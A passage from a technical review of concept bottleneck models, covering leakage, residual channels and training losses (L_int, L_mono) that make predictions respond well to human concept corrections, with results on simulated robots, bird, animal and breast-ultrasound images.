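Which model is better depends on how often the user is right. Suppose a correct value raises one model's accuracy by 10 points and a wrong value lowers it by 10, while a less responsive model gains 4 points from a correct value and loses 2 from a wrong one. The first model is better only if the user is right more than 57% of the time.

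### Simulated robots

With real photographs, it is hard to tell whether a poor response to corrections comes from the model or the data. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore generated images of robots, for which they know the exact rule linking concepts to labels. The robots belong to two types, Glorps and Drents, and differ in nine body parts. The images are only 32 pixels wide, which makes some parts very hard to detect.

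In one version of the task, Drents are rare. The probability that a robot is a Glorp is the sigmoid of

4.2 × (5 × closed mouth + 8 × pointy feet − 5 × knees + 2)

The bracket is negative only for a robot with an open mouth, flat feet and knees, where it equals −3. Such a robot is almost certainly a Drent, and every other robot is almost certainly a Glorp. As a result, 87.5% of the robots are Glorps. The models had seven concepts, including the three in the rule, so the concept set was complete. But the encoder could predict two of those three no better than chance.

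An oracle corrected a robot's concepts only if the model's own probabilities implied a more than 20% chance that the true values would change the predicted type. Suppose the encoder correctly detects an open mouth and flat feet but gives knees a probability of 0.4. The model predicts "Glorp", but there is a 40% chance that the true value for knees will change this to "Drent", so the oracle corrects the knees.

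The table gives the accuracy after perfect corrections, averaged over four training runs. Two of the models, ProbCBM and ECBM, are explained below.

| Model | None | Up to one | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 83.9% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| CEM | 86.4% | 93.2% | 93.3% | 95.9% |
| ProbCBM | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| ECBM | 86.9% | 83.4% | 84.0% | 93.7% |

The plain CBM started with the lowest accuracy, below the 87.5% that always answering "Glorp" would get, and ended with the highest. It passes hard concept values to its label predictor, which Skirzyński and colleagues trained independently, so the predictor was well suited to true values. The remaining 2.7% error may come mostly from robots that the selection rule skipped, since "all" means all the concepts of the selected robots.

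The CEM also gained a lot, even from correcting concepts its encoder couldn't detect. RandInt had let the label loss shape the "present" and "absent" vectors, so the vectors for knees differed in a way that mattered for the label. On the faces, the CEM's advantage came from information about missing concepts, but here no relevant concept was missing, and the simpler model did better.

### ProbCBM: two vectors that are nearly the same

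ProbCBM, a probabilistic CBM, represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, which lets it model uncertainty. Before a correction, the vector comes from the image. A correction replaces it with a "present" or "absent" vector that is the same for every image.

ProbCBM learns these two vectors by matching them to its concept detector. If the detector can't distinguish robots with knees from robots without them, the two vectors end up nearly identical. Entering "knees" then gives the label predictor almost the same input as entering "no knees". Skirzyński and colleagues also made random corrections while training ProbCBM, so training with corrections isn't enough if the label loss doesn't shape the vectors.

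ProbCBM had the highest starting accuracy in the table, 87.5%, because it answered "Glorp" for every robot, so it found none of the Drents. A first correction left its accuracy unchanged. The selection rule may have contributed to this, because it skips a robot when no correction is likely to change the prediction.

ProbCBM can respond well to correction when its detector works. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) corrected 60% of the concept groups on the bird data, its accuracy rose from 68% to 97%. On the faces, its accuracy before correction was 31.7%. Its fixed vectors can't carry information about missing attributes, and after corrections it did much worse than the CEM-type models on tasks with missing concepts.

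### ECBM: the first correction changes the method

The *energy-based* CBM (ECBM) learns to predict both the concepts and the label from one encoding of the image. Before any correction, it predicts the label directly from that encoding. After a correction, it predicts the label from the concept values, using the user's values for the corrected concepts and its own predictions for the rest.

The first correction therefore gives the model one true value but stops it from using the image directly, leaving it dependent on concept predictions that are often wrong. Its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.4%, a partial intervention harm of 3.5 percentage points in task error. Accuracy rose above its starting point only when the oracle corrected every concept, reaching 93.7%.

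Skirzyński and colleagues entered each model's own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1, to separate the effect of making a correction from the effect of the value entered. These rounded predictions supply no new information. They used a second version of the task, in which the two types are equally common and no single concept decides the label. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received new values.

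| Model | Own predictions, rounded | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| CEM | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| ProbCBM | −15.3 | +3.2 |
| ECBM | −11.2 | −1.6 |

The first column shows how much accuracy is lost through the replacement itself. The plain CBM loses none, because it already uses rounded values. For ECBM, true values give 9.6 points more accuracy than its own predictions, but the replacement loses 11.2 points, so its accuracy falls overall. The CEM loses the most through the replacement, but it gains much more from true values.

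Over all the robots in this second version, ECBM's accuracy again fell after up to one correction, from 87.3% to 85.0%, while the plain CBM's rose from 84.5% to 91.8%.

### Feet that nobody had listed

CEMs can make up for missing concepts in the face data, but they didn't do so for every gap in the robot data. In another test on the second version of the task, Skirzyński and colleagues trained the models on robots with only six of the ten types of foot. The concept list replaced "pointy feet" with one concept for each of those six types. In the test images, 40% of the robots had a type of foot that wasn't on the list. For these robots, all six foot concepts were correctly "absent", so the concepts couldn't show whether the feet were pointy.

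With every concept corrected, the plain CBM correctly classified 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. The CEM's overall accuracy rose from 85.8% to 87.6%. None of the four models was more accurate than a standard network, which reached 88%.

The CEM's vectors did contain the missing information, since a simple classifier trained on the vectors of robots with unlisted feet could tell pointy from flat with at least 99% accuracy. When Skirzyński and colleagues instead trained it on robots with listed feet, its accuracy on those with unlisted feet ranged from 30% to 90% over four runs. A label predictor trained on the listed types therefore couldn't reliably use the information. On CelebA, by contrast, the two missing attributes vary among the training photographs, so the label predictor can learn how the vectors reflect them.

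### Experts who are sometimes wrong

Using the complete concept set again, Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who answers each question about a concept correctly 80% of the time. With up to one answer per robot, the plain CBM's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 88.6%. It rose only to 86.6% with up to three answers, and to 86.0% with answers for all seven concepts. An expert who answers seven questions makes 1.4 mistakes on average, and some of these probably replace correct predictions.

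Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a language model, then answered the questions from a larger version of the image. It was also right about 80% of the time overall, but the CBM's accuracy fell slightly, to 83.9% with up to one answer. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on knees, where it was right only half the time. Knees were also the concept that most often needed correcting, because the CBM's encoder couldn't detect them.

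To confirm this, Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the expert's and the language model's answers about knees and left all the others alone. The language model's answers then raised the CBM's accuracy to 88.5%, while accuracy with the expert's answers was only 84.0%.

Because of the same concept, a plausible design choice can remove most of the benefit of correction. A developer might not want knees to count against a robot being a Glorp, since both types can have them. When Skirzyński and colleagues imposed this constraint, the CBM gave knees a weight of zero. It became more accurate before correction, because it no longer relied on a concept it couldn't detect. But correcting every concept added only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8, so after correction the constrained model was less accurate than the original.

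## Birds with most of the concepts missing

In CUB-Incomplete, a reduced version of the bird data, models have to tell 200 species apart with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. With ordinary training, several types of model that fill the gap with other information from the photograph stop responding to corrections. An extra term in the training loss makes them respond again, but users still can't see much of what the predictions are based on.

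### The dilemma of an incomplete set

CUB-Incomplete keeps seven of the 28 concept groups, chosen at random: bill shape, bill length, bill colour, head pattern, breast colour, wing shape and tail pattern. All photographs of a species still share the same labels, but some species now share all 22 values with another species. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the true values, and it identified 84.9% of the birds. If every species were equally common, that would correspond to about 170 different combinations of values.

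They did the same with AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, keeping 9 of its 85 concepts. The table gives accuracy without corrections, except in the last row, which is for the classifier trained on true concepts.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| CEM with RandInt | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Standard network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| True concepts only | 84.9% | 76.2% |

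A strict bottleneck can't get much above the accuracy in the last row, however many concepts a user corrects. On the animals, even a fully corrected hard CBM would be about 16 points less accurate than an uncorrected standard network.

A residual channel can supply the missing information, but the model may then barely respond to corrections, as happened with the hybrid model on the faces. A developer seems to have to choose between adequate accuracy and a model that users can correct.

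### When leakage is benign

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model can have both. If the concepts don't determine the label, an accurate model has to get the missing information elsewhere, which counts as leakage. The aim should therefore be to control leakage instead of removing it.

The argument divides the representation of each concept i into the part that a correction changes, C̄_i, and a residual part that it leaves alone, R_i. Leakage is *benign* if two conditions hold. The first is *sufficiency*:

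I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Here I is mutual information, Y is the label, X is the image, C is the set of true concepts and R is all the residual parts together. The condition means that the residual parts contain all the information the image contains about the label beyond what the true concepts provide.

The other condition is *localisation*:

I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i)

The subscript −i means "all concepts except i", and Ĉ is the model's representation of the concepts. The condition means that the part that a correction changes adds as much information about the label as the true concept would. If the residual part held a second copy of the concept, C̄_i would add almost nothing, so the left side would be close to zero.

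Suppose two species share all 22 values but differ in leg colour, and a hybrid model has one unlabelled value, u. Sufficiency requires u to reflect leg colour or something else that separates the two species. Localisation requires u not to reveal the bill shape as well. The hybrid model that missed a smile violated localisation because its unlabelled value also reflected whether the person was smiling.

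Both conditions describe the information available to the label predictor, not how it uses that information. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore presents them as necessary, but not enough, for a model to be both accurate and correctable. Verghese and colleagues later proved that true corrections can do harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds.

### A loss for the fully corrected model

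To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output after every concept is set to its true value, so L_int is the label loss of the fully corrected model. Training minimises the usual joint loss plus λ_int·L_int, where λ_int sets the weight of the new term. This requires only one more pass through the label predictor, and it lengthened CEM training by about 10%.

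L_int generalises independent training. In a plain CBM that passes on probabilities, full correction replaces the encoder's whole output with c, so L_int becomes L_Y(f(c), y), the loss that independent training uses for the label predictor. As λ_int grows without limit, the label predictor learns only from true concepts, as in an independent model. In a model with a residual part, the label predictor learns from the true concepts and the residual values together. RandInt has a similar effect but corrects only some of the concepts at a time.

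The link to sufficiency takes a short derivation. Assume that L_Y is log loss, that corrections leave R unchanged and that the label predictor makes the best possible use of its inputs. The loss of the fully corrected model is then

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower L_int only by raising the second term, which must be high for sufficiency.

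L_int doesn't enforce localisation directly. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation arises because neural networks tend to learn the simpler of two solutions. If the true bill shape always appears in the same place during the corrected pass, using it there is simpler than detecting the bill shape again and storing a second copy elsewhere. The experiments give this hypothesis some support.

### Flat curves, and how they changed

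Without L_int, some leaky models responded to corrections on CUB-Incomplete and others didn't:

| Curve without L_int | Models |
|---|---|
| Rising | CEM with RandInt, ProbCBM, hybrid with a small residual channel |
| Flat or falling | joint CBM with raw scores, hybrid with 500 unlabelled values, CEM without RandInt |

All of these models gained from corrections when they had the full set of 112 concepts, although the CEM without RandInt gained very little. Missing concepts therefore seem to have made the problem worse. They can't be the whole explanation, since the 22 true values are enough to identify about 85% of the birds. The label predictors of the models in the second row couldn't make good use of those values.

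Adding L_int made all three respond to corrections. The clearest comparison is between the hybrid with 500 unlabelled values and an independent CBM. Before any correction, the hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds and the independent CBM identified 47.6%, though they predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. After enough corrections, the hybrid was also more accurate than the independent CBM with every concept corrected.

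The 26-point lead comes from the extra values, not from L_int. L_int mainly made the hybrid correctable without lowering its accuracy, which RandInt had failed to do for hybrid models in 2022.

Espinosa Zarlenga then trained a network with no concept loss. The corrected pass replaced 22 values in its second-to-last layer with the true concepts, but nothing in the ordinary pass specified what those values should represent. Correcting them still made the network more accurate, and the 22 values predicted the true concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%.

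This can happen because both passes use the same label predictor. Suppose value 7 is set to 1 in the corrected pass whenever the bird has a hooked bill. The label predictor learns to associate a high value there with species that have hooked bills. In the ordinary pass, the encoder can then lower the label loss by making value 7 high for the same birds, even though the concept labels enter training only through the corrections.

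On the animals, even plain joint CBMs that pass on probabilities started out more accurate than independent ones when trained with L_int, but they lost accuracy as their concepts were corrected. L_int can't raise a fully corrected plain CBM above the accuracy that the nine true concepts support, about 76%, so a model that starts higher will still lose accuracy. L_int works best in models with a separate place for the information the concepts leave out.

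A large residual channel can also memorise the training images. Espinosa Zarlenga counteracted this on SUN, a dataset of scene images with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class, by randomly switching off 75% of the residual values during training.

### The case against leakage

Critics argue that leakage makes corrections unpredictable and hides the model's reasons. The best evidence that it interferes with corrections comes from Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. For each concept, they calculated how much more the predicted value reveals about the label than the true value does, as a share of the total uncertainty about the label:

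max(0, (I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)) / H(y))

They averaged this score over the concepts and compared it with the accuracy a model loses because its label predictor is poorly suited to true concepts. They measured that loss as the gap in accuracy between the model's own label predictor and one trained on true concepts, with both given true concepts. In eight tests with soft CBMs, the correlation between leakage and lost accuracy ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on artificial images, and was 0.72 on the birds. Removing concepts from the training data increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

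This is strong evidence about plain CBMs, but it is little evidence about models that have a separate residual part and are trained with L_int, because the eight tests included none. Parisini and colleagues note that among CEMs, those that leak more may respond better to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga's reply therefore refutes the claim that leakage always makes a model hard to correct.

The objection about hidden reasons is harder to answer. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the model encodes signs of spread in its value for the grade, a doctor who reads that value can't see what the recommendation is based on. A separate residual channel would let her correct the grade without erasing those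 signs, but she still couldn't read them.

An experiment by Almudévar and colleagues gives an idea of how much information can be hidden in concept values. Models had to recognise the shape of an object in an image, using concepts that carry little information about shape. A plain CBM got all the concepts right and identified the shape in 99.9% of the images. The strictest model, which removes almost all other information from the concept values, was right in only 24.9%. The correct concepts shown to a user of the plain CBM would therefore have explained almost none of its success.

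Good intervention curves can show that a model uses its concepts heavily, but the model may still depend on its residual channel, as Debot and Marra (2025) point out in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. To test for this, they replace the channel's values with ones that don't depend on the image and count how many predictions stay the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low on this test, even on a task the concepts were sufficient to solve.

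Parisini and colleagues found a related problem in CEMs trained with random corrections. On the birds, of a concept's two vectors, the one that matched its true value contained more information about the species. A correction selects that vector, so part of the gain may come from this extra information rather than from the concept itself.

Espinosa Zarlenga tests this by comparing the label predictor's five most heavily weighted inputs for each species in the hybrid model with those in an independent CBM. With L_int, an average of 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as for two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without L_int, the average was 2.0. So with L_int, the hybrid model does seem to use the named concepts in much the same way as a model without a residual channel.

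But the largest weights don't show how much the other inputs matter together. Five concepts with a weight of 2 each can add at most 10 to a species' score, while 500 unlabelled values between 0 and 1, with a weight of 0.1 each, can add as much as 50. The accuracy figures also suggest that the unlabelled values matter a lot. The hybrid must have been right on at least a quarter of the test photographs that the independent model got wrong, even though its concept predictions were no better.

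Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, which is reasonable, and that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing, which is doubtful. A hard independent CBM's answer depends only on its concepts. They therefore explain the answer completely, even when it is wrong, although they can't fully explain which species the bird belongs to.

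Which model is better depends on the use. A birdwatcher would probably accept hidden evidence to gain 26 points of accuracy, but a doctor who has to justify a treatment might not. Parisini and colleagues advise against using concept-based models when the available concepts can't support the task.

Training can also limit a model's use of the hidden part, or residual channel. Debot and Marra penalize a model when its predictions with and without this channel differ. In a model that judged whether a face was young, this moved the largest weights from unlabelled values to concepts such as grey hair and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The penalty also made models respond more to corrections. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) switches off the whole channel at random during training, so that users can later get a prediction based on the concepts alone.

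### Corrections that also change the residual values

The residual stochastic CBM, which Marcou and colleagues introduced in October 2026, updates its residual values to fit what the user has entered, unlike an ordinary hybrid model. For each image, it predicts a joint normal distribution over the raw scores of the concepts and of 20 residual values, including how strongly they vary together. With one concept and one residual value, a correction changes the residual's mean to

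new μ_r = μ_r + (σ_rc / σ_c²)·(s − μ_c)

Here μ_c and μ_r are the predicted means of the concept's score and the residual's score, σ_c² is the variance of the concept's score, σ_rc is the covariance of the two scores, and s is the concept's score after the correction. Suppose the model gives "hooked bill" a mean of −1 and a variance of 2, its covariance with the residual is 1, and the residual's mean is −0.5. If the user's correction sets the score for "hooked bill" to 3, the residual's mean rises by (1/2) × 4 = 2, to 1.5. If the covariance were zero, the residual's mean wouldn't change.

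Marcou and colleagues trained the model with L_int. On CUB-Incomplete, it identified 68.2% of the birds before correction, compared with 64.8% for both the CEM and the standard network. With all 22 concepts corrected, it exceeded 90%, which is more than a classifier could achieve from the true concepts alone. The CEM was slightly more accurate after full correction, but the model trained with L_int was more accurate after only a few corrections, when users are most likely to stop.

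On the animals with nine concepts, it started at 91.8%, about the same as the CEM. The first few corrections made its concept predictions slightly worse on average, so an update can also spread errors.

L_int seems to matter more than the updating. Without it, the version with 20 residual values still responded to corrections, but a version with 500 barely did, even though corrections updated its residual values too. With L_int, both versions responded strongly. Marcou and colleagues didn't test a version with L_int that leaves the residual values unchanged, so it isn't clear how much the updating adds.

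They also point out that a concept and a residual value can rise and fall together across photographs but have little covariance within a single photograph. In that case, correcting the concept hardly changes the residual value. Another drawback is that the covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of variables. With 22 concepts and 20 residual values, it has 1,764 entries. With 500 residual values instead, it has more than 272,000.

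## Correcting some concepts and leaving others

L_int trains a model for the case where a user corrects every concept. Most users will probably correct only a few, which can make a prediction worse even when correcting all of them would make it right.

A hypothetical model has two yes-or-no concepts, c₁ and c₂, and answers "positive" when c₁ − c₂ is at least 0. In one image both concepts are absent, so the right answer is "positive". The encoder predicts that both are present, but the model still answers correctly because 1 − 1 and 0 − 0 are both 0. If a user corrects only c₁, the model computes 0 − 1 = −1 and answers "negative". Correcting c₂ as well restores the right answer.

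The encoder's two mistakes had cancelled out, as they did for the invented knee D. If the user had corrected c₂ first, the score would have been 1 − 0 = 1 and the answer would have stayed right throughout, so the harm depends on the order of the corrections. This harm can occur without leakage or a missing concept, since the two concepts here determine the answer completely and the label predictor's rule is correct.

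A partial correction can also produce a combination of concepts that was absent from the label predictor's training data. Verghese and colleagues point out that this can happen even with a complete concept set. Suppose every bird in the training data has a crown and throat of the same colour. If the encoder predicts red for both when they are actually black, and the user corrects only the crown, the label predictor receives a black crown and a red throat, and nothing in its training determines which label it should predict.

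Models that update related concepts after a correction, such as the one by Singhi and colleagues and the ECBM from *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), might avoid both problems. If the encoder tends to get c₁ and c₂ wrong together, such a model could use the correction of c₁ as evidence that c₂ is wrong too. But updating doesn't guarantee that a correction will help, since ECBM's accuracy on the simulated robots fell after the first one.

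An ideal predictor would use all such evidence. Lai and colleagues show that true corrections can't raise its average log loss, whether the user corrects some concepts or all. The average loss falls by I(Y; C_S | X), the information that the corrected concepts C_S add about the label Y once the image X is known, and this can't be negative. So if true corrections raise a model's average log loss, the model isn't making the best use of them.

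### A residual value that depends on a wrong concept

A correction can also leave the information in a residual channel unchanged. Verghese and colleagues used this in their October 2026 proof that localisation and near-sufficiency don't make corrections safe.

Their construction is the example from the definition of intervention harm, in which the squared error rose but the share of wrong answers didn't. It has one listed concept, C, and one factor that is missing from the list, U. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The label is

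Y = C + b·U

where b sets how much the omitted factor counts. The encoder's prediction of the concept, Ĉ, is wrong with probability p. The model also has a residual value, Z, which is 1 if Ĉ and U differ and 0 if they are equal.

The label predictor recovers the omitted factor U by reversing this comparison. It sets U to 1 if the concept value and Z differ, and to 0 if they are equal, then outputs the concept value plus b times U. Before any correction, it always recovers U correctly, even when Ĉ is wrong, because Z was computed from the same Ĉ. The output is off by 1 whenever the concept is wrong, so with p = 0.1 the mean squared error is 0.1.

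The table shows one case with b = 2, where C = 1, U = 0 and the encoder predicts 0 for the concept. The true label is 1.

| | Concept value | Residual value | Recovered factor | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 (wrong) | 0 | 0 (right) | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 (right) | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 4 |

Correcting the concept leaves Z unchanged. Z was relative to the wrong concept value, so comparing it with the right one gives the wrong value for U. In every case where the encoder was wrong, the error grows from 1 to b, so the mean squared error rises from p to b²p, or from 0.1 to 0.4.

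The share of wrong answers stays at 10%, so the correction does harm only by making the errors larger, and they grow without limit as b grows. Raising b also increases the variance of Y, which is (1 + b²)/4. When b = 2, the variance is 1.25, and the correction raises the squared error from 8% to 32% of it. With p = 0.1, the squared error after correction stays below 40% of the variance however large b is.

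Sufficiency is also far from satisfied at p = 0.1. The residual value should supply 0.69 nats of information about the label beyond what the true concept provides, but it falls short by 0.33. A smaller p reduces this shortfall but makes harmful cases rarer. At p = 0.001, the shortfall is only 0.008 nats, but b has to be about 17 to keep the rise in squared error at 0.3.

The theorem also doesn't establish how often trained models behave like this one, and training with L_int would discourage this behaviour. If Z were equal to U, correcting the concept would remove every error, so the loss after full correction would be 0 instead of 0.4. L_int therefore favours that encoding.

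Another remedy is to update the residual value along with the concept, as Marcou and colleagues' model does. In the construction, Z equals Ĉ when U is 0 and the opposite of Ĉ when U is 1. Their model estimates a separate covariance for each image, so in principle it could learn this relationship and change Z when a user corrects the concept. They tested how average accuracy changed with random corrections but didn't measure partial harm.

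The theorem is for a model with a single listed concept, where correcting that concept is a full correction, so it strictly concerns endpoint harm. Verghese and colleagues argue that the same mechanism applies to partial corrections, because each one changes a concept and leaves the rest of the model's representation unchanged.

### Simulated data and a penalty for harmful steps

To measure harm in trained models, Verghese and colleagues began with simulated data. The yes-or-no label depended on five listed concepts, between 2 and 15 unlisted ones, and random noise. They trained Hybrid CBMs with five residual values, which stayed fixed during corrections. With only five listed concepts, they could test all 32 possible sets of corrections and all 120 orders of making them.

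Without special training, 84% of the correction paths were harmful. With L_int, correcting all five concepts lowered the average loss, but some partial corrections still raised it. This is unsurprising because L_int does not constrain partially corrected states.

They therefore added a penalty on each harmful step:

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ_S∪{i} − ℓ_S)

S is the set of concepts already corrected, i is the next one, and ℓ is the label loss on a single training example. If correcting a wing colour raises the loss on one photograph from 0.4 to 0.6, the penalty for that step is 0.2; it is zero if the loss falls. A larger model has far too many possible steps to check them all, so training samples five for each batch of examples, each from a random point in a random order of correcting the concepts.

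Verghese and colleagues let L_mono change the label predictor and the residual values but not the concept predictions, because the encoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by predicting the concepts less accurately.

Adding L_mono to L_int reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. L_mono alone reduced endpoint harm less than L_int did, so the two losses serve different purposes. With moderate weights on both, accuracy changed by at most 0.043 percentage points.

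The study also varied how much the label depended on the unlisted concepts. When this dependence was stronger, endpoint harm was larger and harmful paths were more common, but the size of the largest partial harm showed no such relationship. Missing concepts therefore seem to make partial harm more frequent without making the worst cases worse, at least in this data.

### Birds with 50 concepts

Verghese and colleagues then used the bird photographs in CUB. They drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 recorded attributes, choosing sets that differ in how much they reveal about the species. They used image-level labels. Shin and colleagues had found that corrections could raise the error with such labels. Given the true concepts, a linear classifier still left about 60% of the uncertainty about the species with the most informative set and 86% with the least informative.

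Each model took fixed image features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. It used these features to compute 50 concept probabilities and 32 residual values, which it passed to a linear label predictor. There are 2⁵⁰ possible sets of corrections, too many to test, so the researchers used 512 random correction orders. They measured harm as the rise in log loss, averaged over 2,374 test photographs.

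When the model was trained without L_int or L_mono, correcting all 50 concepts raised the log loss by an average of 0.0198 nats. With L_int alone, correcting them all lowered the loss by an average of 0.0019 nats. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the loss still rose above its starting value at some point before all the concepts were corrected. The table shows how adding L_mono changed the results.

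| | L_int | L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with a harmful partial state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest partial harm (nats, mean over the 80 sets) | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Accuracy before correction | 78.2% | 78.1% |

Harm was greater for the less informative concept sets, but the relationship was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in the incompleteness score was associated with increases of 0.13 standard deviations in endpoint harm, 0.08 in the largest partial harm and 0.19 in the share of harmful orders. Even the best set left most of the uncertainty unresolved, so the study can't show how a nearly complete set would behave.

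### How much this harm matters

The 91.2% is the share of orders in which average log loss rose by more than 10⁻⁸ nats in at least one of the 49 partially corrected states. That threshold is extremely low. If a model gives the right species a probability of 50%, a rise of that size lowers it to 49.9999995%. The 91.2% is therefore not the chance that a user's correction will do harm.

The largest harm from partial correction is a better guide, and it was small. It was a rise of 0.0054 nats, which lowers a probability of 50% to 49.7%. This was the worst result among up to 25,000 partially corrected states for each concept set, so some of it was probably chance. When Lai and colleagues repeated the study and resampled the test photographs, the average maximum rose from 0.0042 to 0.0059 nats, as expected if picking the worst of so many states also picks up random variation.

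With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts improved the log loss by only 0.0019 nats, less than the worst partial correction increased it. With species labels, a full correction can reduce the error to zero, but here the true concepts give much less information about the species, so these models must have relied heavily on the residual values. On average, someone identifying a bird would notice neither the harm nor the gain.

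Averages can hide larger effects on individual photographs, though. In the repeat study, some partial corrections raised a photograph's loss by more than 0.05 nats, which is enough to lower a probability of 50% to 47.6%. L_mono reduced the share of such corrections by 10.6 percentage points, so without it at least one partial correction in ten did that much harm.

Real users also wouldn't correct concepts at random. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some partially corrected states in their tests may be implausible combinations. A user who starts with the most uncertain concepts, or corrects related ones together, might see more or less harm.

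### What the penalty costs

The repeat study also raises doubts about the L_mono objective itself. Lai and colleagues generated 80 new concept sets by the same procedure, and L_mono again reduced the largest partial harm in every one. But it also raised log loss for all 80 sets, even before any correction.

L_mono lowered the largest partial harm by an average of 0.0042 nats, but only because it raised the starting loss. The loss in the worst partially corrected states rose by 0.0069 nats, while the starting loss rose by 0.0111, so the gap between them shrank. Adjusting the models' overall confidence on held-out data removed the clear rise in those worst states, but the starting loss was still 0.0049 nats higher with L_mono.

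Lai and colleagues then tried a much simpler way to reduce harm. They took the models trained with L_int alone and shrank the effect of every correction by a constant factor, typically to about 13% of its original size. These models matched the low partial harm of the models trained with L_mono and had lower log loss before, during and after correction. A model can therefore have lower partial harm simply because corrections change its predictions less.

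L_mono encourages this because it counts rises in loss on single examples and ignores falls. Even an ideal predictor has such rises. Suppose that, judging from a photograph, a bird has a 60% chance of being species A and a 40% chance of being species B. A red crown occurs in 20% of A birds and 90% of B birds. If the user enters "red crown", the ideal predictor lowers the probability of A to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 25%

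That is the right response, but it raises the loss for any red-crowned bird that really is an A. Over all such photographs, entering the true crown colour lowers the average log loss from 0.67 to 0.41 nats. L_mono does not count this improvement and adds an average penalty of 0.17 for the birds whose loss went up, while a model that ignores the crown gets no penalty.

Something similar seems to happen on the real birds. In the models trained with L_mono, 83% of the penalty that remained on the training photographs came from steps that lowered the average loss. This share may be high partly because training had already removed the steps that did harm on average, but it was still 40% in models trained without L_mono. In a small simulation by Lai and colleagues, a weight of 10 on the penalty was enough to make the label predictor ignore the concepts completely. Verghese and colleagues used a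 weight of 100 on the birds, but their models didn't ignore the concepts completely.

With weights of 1 and 3, L_mono achieved only 10% and 28% of the reduction in harm that it achieved at a weight of 100, but the loss after partial corrections did not measurably change. At weights of 10 and above, that loss increased.

Another option is to train on the ordinary label loss of partially corrected examples, without singling out the rises. This didn't reduce measured harm, but it lowered the loss after partial corrections by 0.005 to 0.007 nats compared with L_int alone, and better predictions after a correction are presumably what the user wants.

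### Partial corrections in breast ultrasound

Partial corrections had much larger effects when Lai and colleagues tested models that use breast ultrasound images to predict whether a lesion is malignant. The images came from one private and two public collections. For the BUS-BRA collection, two specialists had recorded six features of each lesion, such as its shape and margin, and a third had settled their disagreements. The researchers tested all 62 ways of correcting some but not all of the six features.

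They compared two ways of training concept embedding models for corrections. One minimises the average loss over the possible corrections of each training image, and the other minimises the loss after the worst correction. The table shows rises and falls in log loss separately, each averaged over all test images and partial corrections.

| Collection | Training on | Rises | Falls | Net fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
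| Private | average | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.021 |
| | worst case | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| BUSI | average | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.058 |
| | worst case | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.039 |
| BUS-BRA | average | 0.101 | 0.219 | 0.117 |
| | worst case | 0.062 | 0.146 | 0.083 |

Partial corrections helped on average in every row but also did substantial harm. Training on the worst case reduced the harm by a third to two fifths, but it reduced the useful changes by a larger absolute amount, so the net benefit was smaller on all three collections.

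The effect on diagnoses was similar. On BUS-BRA, Lai and colleagues chose between the two models by either low harm or low log loss, then corrected two features per image. With the models chosen for low harm, the corrections turned fewer right answers into wrong ones, by 0.7 percentage points, but also fewer wrong answers into right ones, by 2.6 points.

In these comparisons, both models start from the same uncorrected predictions, taken from the model trained on the average, so any difference between them comes from how they respond to corrections. The comparisons don't establish which complete model a hospital should use. In a related test, the result of one comparison reversed when both models started from the other model's predictions.

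The models also predicted the features poorly. Always guessing the most common value would have been more accurate for every feature in BUS-BRA. On lesions where the model trained on the average predicted more than two thirds of the features correctly, log loss after correction did not clearly differ between the two ways of training. Worst-case training lost its net benefit on the lesions whose features the model mostly got wrong, which are also the ones a doctor would most need to correct.

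## Noisy and altered images

Concept bottleneck models make more mistakes on images unlike their training data, such as grainy or blurred scans. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found in 2025 that models which pass on extra information from the image often regained only part of their lost accuracy on such images, even after an oracle had corrected every concept. They called this *leakage poisoning*. It limits corrections where they should be especially useful, because a person can often still read the concepts in these images.

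In most of these experiments, true corrections raised accuracy, but by less than they should have. Intervention harm, where true corrections lower accuracy, was rarer, and the clearest case was on clean images.

### Why the damage survives full correction

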